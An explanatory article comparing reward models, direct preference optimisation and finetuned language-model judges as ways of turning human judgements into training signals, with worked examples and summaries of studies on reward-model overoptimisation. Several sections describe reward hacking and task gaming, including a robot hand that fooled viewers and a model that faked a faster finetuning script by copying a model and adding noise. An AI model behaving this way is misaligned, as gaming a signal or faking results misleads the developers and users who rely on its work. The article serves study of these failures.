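# Reward models, direct training on human judgements and finetuned language models: how they compare as training signals

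## What are the ways of turning human judgements into a training signal?

Developers train AI systems on human judgements when nobody can write down in advance what counts as a good output. No formula measures whether a summary is faithful or advice is sound, but a person who reads two summaries can often tell which is better. Developers collect people's evaluations of a system's outputs and use them to train the system to produce more of what people approved. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described as the central method for finetuning (further training an existing model) the leading language models of the time.

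Developers can fit a second model to predict human judgements, then train the system against its predictions. They can also train the system directly on the judgements, or finetune a language model either to copy approved outputs or to judge in people's place. The choice affects how much human time the training takes and which errors the trained system can learn to exploit.

### Policies, judgements and rewards

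A language model writes one piece of text at a time, drawing each piece according to the probabilities it assigns to every possible next piece. Together, these probabilities determine how likely each complete response to a prompt is. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy, and also use the word for the model being trained. A policy that gives response A a probability of 0.7 will write A in about 70 of 100 attempts at the same prompt. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) to make some responses more probable and others less.

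A judgement is a person's evaluation of an output: a rating on a scale, a comparison of two outputs, a simple approval or a written critique. Comparisons are the most common form in RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is because people often find it much easier to choose between two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

Comparisons do not record how strongly a person prefers one output to another. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of output. People always see a value of 1 in the first kind. In the second, they see a value of 10 on 40% of occasions and overlook it, seeing 0, on the other 60%. Comparisons favour the first kind 60% of the time, although the second has an average value of 4. Ratings would capture the difference, but people rate outputs less consistently than they compare them.

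A reward is a number assigned to an output, with higher numbers for better outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, the output receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

### The routes

In the reward-model approach, developers collect human judgements on a sample of outputs, fit a separate reward model to predict them, and then train the policy by reinforcement learning on the predicted scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They considered human feedback too expensive to use directly as the reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

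Direct training does not use a separate reward model, and it takes two forms. Under live human reward, a person reacts to each output as the policy produces it, and the reaction is the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which people compare pairs of outputs beforehand. Training then raises the probability of the preferred output in each recorded pair relative to the rejected one, using a classification loss that measures how badly the policy separates the two. In this basic form, DPO needs no reinforcement learning and no new outputs during training. Researchers call recorded judgements offline data, and judgements of the current policy's own outputs on-policy data.

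The phrase "finetuning language models" covers two further methods. In imitation finetuning, developers train the policy itself to reproduce outputs that people wrote or approved. In the other method, a language model acts as the judge. It reads an output, often alongside a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria), and gives a verdict that becomes the policy's reward. Developers may finetune the judge on human verdicts or simply prompt it.

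Taken literally, the phrase "finetuned language model" is even broader, because DPO also finetunes a language model and a reward model usually starts as one. Liu and colleagues explain that developers remove the final output layer of a pretrained model and add a part that produces a single score.

Surveys group these methods differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counts three things as reward models: a scorer that outputs a number, a language-model judge, and the implicit reward that a DPO-trained policy encodes in its probabilities. This grouping makes sense because all three can rank outputs, but it is less helpful for comparing ways of training. A separate scorer or judge can grade text the policy has just written, whereas basic DPO learns only from the recorded pairs.

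### How comparisons become rewards

Suppose that 100 people compare two responses to the same prompt, and that 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, and the people have supplied only a count of votes. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

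P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Solving the formula for the reward gap in the 70–30 vote gives ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

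Only the difference between two responses' rewards has meaning. Rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as rewards of 100.85 and 100, and Liu and colleagues note that no number of comparisons can distinguish such pairs. A reward model's scores can therefore show whether one response is better than another to the same prompt, but not whether either is good.

The model also leaves out why the vote split. The gap is 0.85 whether each of the 100 people was torn and leaned towards A, or 70 firmly wanted A and 30 firmly wanted B. According to Casper and colleagues, the techniques of 2023 modelled such differences between people as noise, so the majority won. They cite three well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. Two people drawn at random from the 100 would agree 58% of the time, so A and B are somewhat more contested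 than the typical pair in those projects.

Explaining preferences by hidden rewards also assumes that if people prefer response A to B and B to C, they tend to prefer A to C. No set of rewards can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, with C preferred to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences can be circular, for instance when different qualities decide different comparisons.

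### What each route makes of a 70–30 vote

A policy might start out writing A and B equally often. Imitation finetuning on the winners would then train it on 70 copies of A and 30 copies of B. This training makes the examples as probable as possible, so the policy ends up writing A 70% of the time, matching the split among the people.

Developers don't always want a model to reproduce the proportions in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes: a language model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. Training on rewards can move the model away from those proportions because it favours the better response over a typical one.

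Pushed to its limit, however, reward training would produce A every time. It would also send the policy in search of outputs on which the reward is unreliable. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without any restraint often learn to write nonsense. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for departing from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probability of each response, then averages over the responses that the new policy writes. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. The training objective is then

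average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where the penalty weight β sets the price of moving. The table works this out for the example, with β = 0.5, a reward of 0.85 for A and a reward of 0 for B.

| Share of A in the policy's responses | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the reference policy) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
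| 84% | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The best policy writes A 84% of the time. A general formula gives the same answer without trial and error. It multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the odds of A over B become e^(0.85/0.5), which equals (7/3)², or 49 to 9.

The reward-model route reaches this policy in two steps, first fitting the gap of 0.85 and then running reinforcement learning with the penalty. DPO reaches it in one step, because Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the policy's own probabilities, relative to those of the reference policy, replace the reward. Their loss is lowest at the same 84%. The two methods therefore have the same ideal end point in theory, but Liu and colleagues conclude that their relative merits in practice depend on the amount of data,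 how flexible the models are, and how well the assumptions about preferences hold.

The figure of 84% depends as much on the developer's choice of β as on the judgements of the 100 people. At β = 1 the optimum in this example is 70%, the same as under imitation. At β = 0.1 it is above 99.9%, and with no penalty it is 100%, so the model never gives the response that 30 people preferred. Raheja and Pochhi call this last outcome preference collapse.

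The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy had written A only 10% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 would write A 38% of the time, so it would still mostly write the response that most people liked less. Imitation finetuning run to convergence would reach 70% from either starting point.

### Three places where training can fail

These calculations assume that the votes are reliable and that training does what the formulas prescribe. Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by the stage where they arise: the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy. The same division works for the other methods, though they lack some of these stages.

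A person makes a judgement error when they approve an output that they would reject if they were better informed. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because viewers could not tell from that angle whether it had grasped the object. In another study, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. If A won its 70 votes through a confident falsehood, a larger panel of equally uninformed people would only make the mistaken gap of 0.85 more precise.

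A reward model or judge makes a prediction error when it gives a verdict that the people it stands for would not give. This can happen even when the votes are correct, because many scoring rules fit the same votes. If A was longer than B, a rule that rewards length explains the 70–30 result as well as a rule that rewards clarity. The two rules give different results only on new responses, which reinforcement learning keeps producing.

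Even when every reward during training is correct, the policy may learn something other than the intended goal if the two coincide in training. Suppose the best answers in training always happened to agree with the user. A policy that learned to agree would earn full reward, and the fault would show only when a user was wrong.

The three sources of error can be distinguished by checking how the training signal and the judges would rate a bad output. If the signal would score it low, the error is in the policy. If the signal would score it high but the judges would reject it, the error is in the predictor. If the judges would also approve it until someone told them what they had missed, the error is in their judgement.

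Judgement errors can enter by every route, because every route takes its standard from people at some point. Prediction errors depend on the design. Live human reward has no predictor to exploit, while the reward-model and judge routes rely on one throughout. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research organisation FAR AI, rates the risk that a system will exploit the models that help to train it as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low to medium for imitation. The ratings differ because the system's incentive to exploit those models is high under a learned reward and low under imitation, while its ability to do so is medium in both cases. These are the post's own estimates, not measurements.

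### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers disagree about which of the first two kinds of error to call reward hacking. Some use the term only when a policy exploits a reward model's mispredictions, reasoning that the reward model gives the reward and people only supply the data used to train it. Others reserve it for policies that fool the people, and see a reward model that mispredicts as one that needed more data. Casper and colleagues use it for both. They attribute reward hacking to differences between reward models and the people whose judgements they are trained on, and add that these models reflect what people approve of rather than what benefits them.

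*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking even more broadly, as exploiting any gap between the true objective and the signal that stands in for it, whether that signal comes from human labels, an AI judge or an automatic check such as a unit test. The paper also cites a stricter formal definition, under which optimising the stand-in must lower the expected true reward.

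Reward hacking is also confused with cheating on a task set in a prompt. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this task gaming. In its example, a model asked to make a finetuning script run faster had the script copy an existing model and add random noise to imitate the effect of training. Such behaviour may come from a faulty training reward, but the post argues that it can also arise without one, for instance after training on documents that describe reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, likewise separates exploiting a learned reward from tampering with tests or the computing environment.

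The most useful sense of reward hacking for comparing training signals includes both judgement and prediction errors, because a route can remove one source of error and leave the other. In this sense, reward hacking means raising the training signal by exploiting its errors, without the improvement that developers wanted to measure. Experimenters look for it by holding back a better measure, the gold reward, and checking whether it rises with the proxy reward used in training. A policy that writes ever longer answers because the reward model overrates length is exploiting a prediction error. If a policy writes ever more confident falsehoods because the 70 people believed one, it is exploiting a judgement error, and a gold reward taken from the same 70 people would not reveal it.

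## How does a learned reward model work, and what does it save?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output the policy produces during training, but people can read only a small share of them. A reward model is trained on people's judgements to predict how they would judge the rest.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a reward model to build InstructGPT, a finetuned version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. InstructGPT is now of historical interest, but Liu and colleagues still describe its training steps as the standard pipeline.

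### From rankings to a score

OpenAI first finetuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference policy. It also wrote most of the responses that people then judged.

A team of about 40 contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking several responses at once is efficient because ranking 4 gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking 9 gives 36. The rankings therefore contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties.

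The next step is to fit a model that turns any prompt and response into a single score. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model converts the text into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them for one model with 7 billion parameters), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. The weights are the same for every response, so when a comparison between A and B changes them, it also changes the scores of all other responses that resemble A or B, including ones that nobody has written yet. This is how the reward model generalises from few judgements. In practice, developers usually adjust the whole network, not just these weights.

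Training minimises a loss that follows from the Bradley–Terry model. For each comparison, the loss is

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.6, and a person prefers A. A's score minus B's is −0.5, so the model assigns this choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores move to 0.5 and 0.3, the probability rises to 55% and the loss falls to 0.60.

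If the only vote were for A, training would keep widening the gap between the two scores without limit, but votes for B push the scores the other way. The table shows the loss when 100 people split 70–30 in favour of A.

| Reward gap, A minus B | Predicted chance of preferring A | Loss on each vote for A | Loss on each vote for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
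| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The average is lowest at a gap of 0.85, where the predicted probability matches the vote. A gap of 3 gives a higher average than no gap, because the model then makes a confident prediction that is wrong for 30 of the 100 people.

To test how well reward models predict the judgements of people they have not learned from, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models picked the preferred response in 72.4% of new comparisons by contractors in those four groups, and in 69.6% of comparisons by the group left out. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Against individual votes, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would score from about 73%, if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly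 split on the rest, to about 84%, if every pair were equally contested. The reward models could have been close to the best possible score or more than ten points short of it.

### Training the policy on the score

Reinforcement learning then runs without people. The reward model scores each response the policy generates, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty from the score. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the policy, limiting how much it can change in one update.

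OpenAI set the penalty weight β at 0.02. If the new policy is 100 times as likely as the reference policy to write a response, the penalty is 0.02 × ln(100), or 0.09, so a score of 1.50 becomes 1.41. This penalty is small, but training usually stops long before the policy reaches the optimum for that β. InstructGPT's policies each wrote about 256,000 responses to 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

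Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs, refit the reward model and train again. OpenAI did some of this, but most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The example answers account for part of this gain, since a model finetuned on them alone ranked between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

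### How much human time it saves

Christiano and colleagues had measured the saving five years earlier, on 8 simulated robotics tasks and 7 Atari video games. Their contractors took three to five seconds to watch two clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and choose the better one. The training algorithm had no access to the game's score and learned only from a reward model that the team fitted to 700 human comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game.

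Each Atari policy trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play. Contractors saw clips covering at most 0.6% of it. The reward model supplied the reward at every step, or about 9,000 rewards for each human comparison. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36, based on five hours of work at the US minimum wage, and the cost of computing at about $25. At the same wage, paying someone to watch all the play in real time would have cost about $6,700. They estimate that a reward model reduces the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

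With 700 human comparisons, the robotics policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. On most of the games, human comparisons worked about as well as or slightly worse than simulated ones based on the game's score. On Q\*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. The team ran each task only once with human comparisons, so small differences mean little. The method's practical value is clearer in a task with no ready-made score, where it taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, using less than an hour of human time.

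InstructGPT's reward model saved human work because it was reused. Contractors had already ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 responses, about as many as the 256,000 that the reward model scored in a single reinforcement-learning run. But Ouyang and colleagues used the same reward model to train policies of three sizes, each in two variants, which required about 1.5 million scores. They also used it to choose between saved versions of other models. The reward model also saved time by scoring responses immediately. With live human reward, training would have had to pause before each update while people judged 512 responses.

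The 9,000 rewards per comparison are extrapolations that add no human judgement, and they are useful only as long as the new outputs resemble those that people compared.

### Why developers keep collecting comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when this condition fails. In their standard method, people compared clips of the latest policy throughout training. For the Atari games, the team first collected 500 comparisons of an untrained policy, then collected more at a gradually decreasing rate. The team trained the reward model on only the most recent 3,000 comparisons so that it kept up with the policy's behaviour.

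In one variant, the team collected all the comparisons before training began, and the policies did poorly. On Pong, a table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The comparisons came from a program that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, so the rallies resulted from errors in the reward model's predictions, not in the judgements. The model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained little information about scoring.

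The benefit of selecting which clips to compare was less clear. The team trained three reward models and asked people to judge the pairs on which the models disagreed most, expecting those answers to be the most informative. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Ratings or comparisons

Developers can also fit a reward model to ratings. They ask people to score each response on a scale and train the model to predict the score, usually by minimising the squared error. For a long time nobody could say whether ratings or comparisons were better, because the available datasets of each covered different prompts and responses.

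Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which of the two was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed most and those with no clear winner, which left 7,118 pairs. They finetuned the same 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of data and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

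The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. The standard Bradley–Terry loss, which uses only the direction of each preference, gave 91.5%. Multiplying each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", raised this to 92.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the judgements matters little as long as the loss uses all the information people gave. The differences are small, and a benchmark made of pairs cannot test whether a response's score is meaningful without a comparison.

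Training first on ratings and then on weighted comparisons worked best, with a score of 93.7%. The two kinds of data seem to contain different information. When annotators had given two responses the same rating, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale misses. Ratings, unlike comparisons, have a fixed meaning. A predicted 4 means a perfectly helpful response, so developers can discard all training examples below a chosen score. They have no such cut-off with the best comparison-trained model, whose scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark.

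Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the games. They generated both kinds of feedback from the true reward, so the test shows which kind is easier for a model to learn from but doesn't measure how reliably people give them.

### Why accuracy is not enough

RewardBench, like most reward model benchmarks, measures accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy does not determine how well a policy learns from the reward model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them.

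They measure those distances by the reward variance, the average squared distance of a response's score from the mean, taken over the responses the policy writes. If the policy's usual responses all receive nearly the same score, the variance is low and training does little to favour one over another. In the table's invented example, A is the best response, B the second best and C the worst.

| Response | Score from reward model X | Score from reward model Y |
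|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.95 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 0 |

X ranks all three pairs correctly, while Y gets one wrong by putting C above B. For a policy that writes A and B half the time each and almost never writes C, the reward variance is 0.0006 under X and 1 under Y. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per response, the initial push towards A is 40 times as strong under Y as under X. If the policy instead writes A and C half the time each, the push is twice as strong under X as under Y. Which reward model is better therefore depends on the policy, even though each model's accuracy stays the same.

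Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this bound ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow where training with a very inaccurate one is fast, though only for simplified policies of the kind in the example.

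They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on gold-labelled comparisons, varying the share that came from the policy's own outputs. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between gold scores while keeping their order, which made it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance. The table shows three of the five trained models, the compressed model and the gold reward, all adjusted to a common scale.

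| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training on a learned model, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, as the policy began to exploit the model's errors. Across the reward models, the early rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with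 a measure combining variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of models, one of which the researchers built to have high accuracy and low variance.

The result fits a puzzling finding by Christiano and colleagues that human comparisons trained a better policy for the driving game Enduro than the game's own score did. Early in training, the policy rarely overtakes another car, so the score barely varies and gives the policy little to learn from. The contractors who made the comparisons tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the policy's early attempts received different rewards.

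Variance alone is no better a guide than accuracy alone. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models on four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65 to 91. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every language model. Training also increased the reward it assigned the most, but the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model differed between language models.

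The training algorithm matters too. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train the same language model with two algorithms. The model started at 55.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses. PPO raised the score to 58.6, and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, raised it to 85.0. The model trained with REINFORCE also wrote longer responses, which the judge may have preferred, but a gap this large shows that a reward model's accuracy determines little about how well the trained model will perform.

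Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several finished responses, because only their order matters. For reinforcement learning, however, developers need to check both accuracy and variance on outputs from the policy they intend to train. In the experiment above, the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own outputs was the most accurate of the five on those outputs, but it would have ranked last on the standard dataset.

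## How do policies exploit errors in a learned reward model?

An error in a reward model does little harm as long as it affects only responses the policy almost never writes. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

### One wrong score

Suppose the policy in the earlier example can also write a third response, C. The policy starts with a 2% chance of writing C and a 49% chance each of writing A and B. None of the 100 people saw C. They would have rated it no better than B, but the reward model scores it 3 points above A.

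The scores are then 0.85 for A, 0 for B and 3.85 for C. The table uses the earlier formula for the best policy, with a penalty weight of 0.5.

| Response | Starting probability | Score | e^(score/0.5) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 6% |
| B | 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 1% |
| C | 0.02 | 3.85 | 2,200 | 44 | 93% |

A response that the policy rarely wrote now makes up almost all of its output. A larger penalty weight would have limited the damage. In the next table, the true reward is the reward the 100 people would have given, which is 0.85 for A and 0 for both B and C.

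| Penalty weight | Share of A | Share of C | KL divergence | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 52% | 4% | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 54% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 0.84 | 1.78 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 93% | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.05 |

The average score rises steadily down the table. The true reward rises slightly while A's share grows relative to B's, then falls as C replaces both. A penalty weight of 0.5 would have worked well if the reward model had scored C correctly, so the right weight depends on errors that developers don't know about.

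The policy has to write C before training can reward it. In eight attempts at a prompt, roughly the number InstructGPT's policies had, it would have a 15% chance of writing C at least once. The reward model's errors also tend to recur across prompts. If it overrates C because C is long, it probably overrates long answers to other prompts too, and rewarding any of them makes the policy's answers longer in general.

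### Measuring the rise and fall

Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward but no longer improves the true one. Measuring it takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model in place of human judges. Its models are now old, but later studies still use its experimental design.

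"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, labelling the better response in 100,000 pairs by its scores. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. The gold model is right by definition, so the experiment measures prediction errors but not judgement errors.

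The team compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it still exploits errors. In the example, 50 attempts include C at least once 64% of the time, and the program keeps C whenever it appears.

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula for each method described the gain in gold reward. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

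best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a describes how quickly the gain from optimisation grows at first, and b describes how strongly errors reduce it later. Both depend on the method and the reward model. According to these formulas, the gain from best-of-n falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaked, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

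The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence for the same gain. The methods look more alike at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

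### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the scores would not make the true reward fall. Suppose each proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward 1 point above average. Choosing higher scores still raises the true reward, but by half as much as the scores.

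Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and at some point extra length stops improving them.

Larger reward models were more robust. As the proxy grew, b shrank smoothly and the gold reward reached a higher peak. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, while collecting four times as many improved it substantially.

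Policy size had little effect on how much the policy exploited the reward model's errors. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less from training. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but not the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments without the penalty.

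### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They find that the highest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their theory assumes that the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain then has two upper limits:

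- A policy at a KL divergence of K from the reference policy can gain at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a share p of these suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can at best pick the winner among roughly 2pM candidates. This limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The lower limit applies, so developers should let K grow roughly in line with ln(pM), because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Each doubling of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. If every response suited every prompt, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the second limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

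To test the rule, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They then measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt.

For the smallest proxy, the proposed curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward across the ten dataset sizes. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a curve based on the square root of the number of comparisons explained 80.3%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. Tests showed no clear difference between the proposed curve and the logarithm for this proxy, but they favoured the proposed curve for the two larger ones.

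The 2022 study showed that more data helps. The new result suggests that the benefit shrinks quickly, and it gives developers a rule for how much optimisation their data can support. But the evidence for the rule is still limited. The labels came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. They approximated it by reweighting the 8,192 responses with the formula from the example of response C. A policy in training can learn to produce responses outside such a pool.

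The theory also assumes that reward models learn nothing from comparisons about responses outside the data, which leaves out most of what makes them useful. The proxies in the experiment did generalise, because they improved the choice of responses to prompts that were not in their training data. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it.

### What current reward models get wrong

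Experiments with a gold reward model show how errors grow under optimisation, but they don't identify the errors in the reward models that developers use. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs to identify such errors. Each pair contains a good ("gold") response and a "hacked" one with a particular kind of flaw.

About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and gold responses. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each gold response to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

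The researchers tested eight publicly available reward models that output a single score. The table shows how often each scored the gold response higher, on average and for the category of flaw where it did worst. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Worst category | Flaw in that category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% | 33.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |
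| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% | 45.7% | Answers a different question |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% | 43.5% | Polished writing hides mistakes |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8 billion | 71.8% | 40.0% | Caveats removed |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% | 21.4% | Caveats removed |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% | 65.7% | Fake or unsupported authority |
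| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% | 60.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |

Five of the eight reward models did worse than chance in at least one category, which their average accuracy doesn't show. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the better response higher in about three-quarters of all pairs, but when the only flaw was missing caveats, it scored the flawed response higher almost four times out of five. Reinforcement learning on its scores would tend to reward a policy for leaving caveats out.

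The 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than two much smaller ones, so size alone did not protect the reward models. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding, because they varied size while keeping the training data and model family the same. The benchmark uses prepared pairs, so it shows which errors a policy could exploit but not which ones it would find.

### Removing known errors

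Liu, Bo and colleagues also propose a way to repair such errors without retraining. These reward models score responses with a weighted sum of features. For each kind of flaw, the researchers take the pairs that the reward model gets wrong and average the difference in features between the hacked and gold responses. They then change the weights so that this difference raises the score less, or even lowers it.

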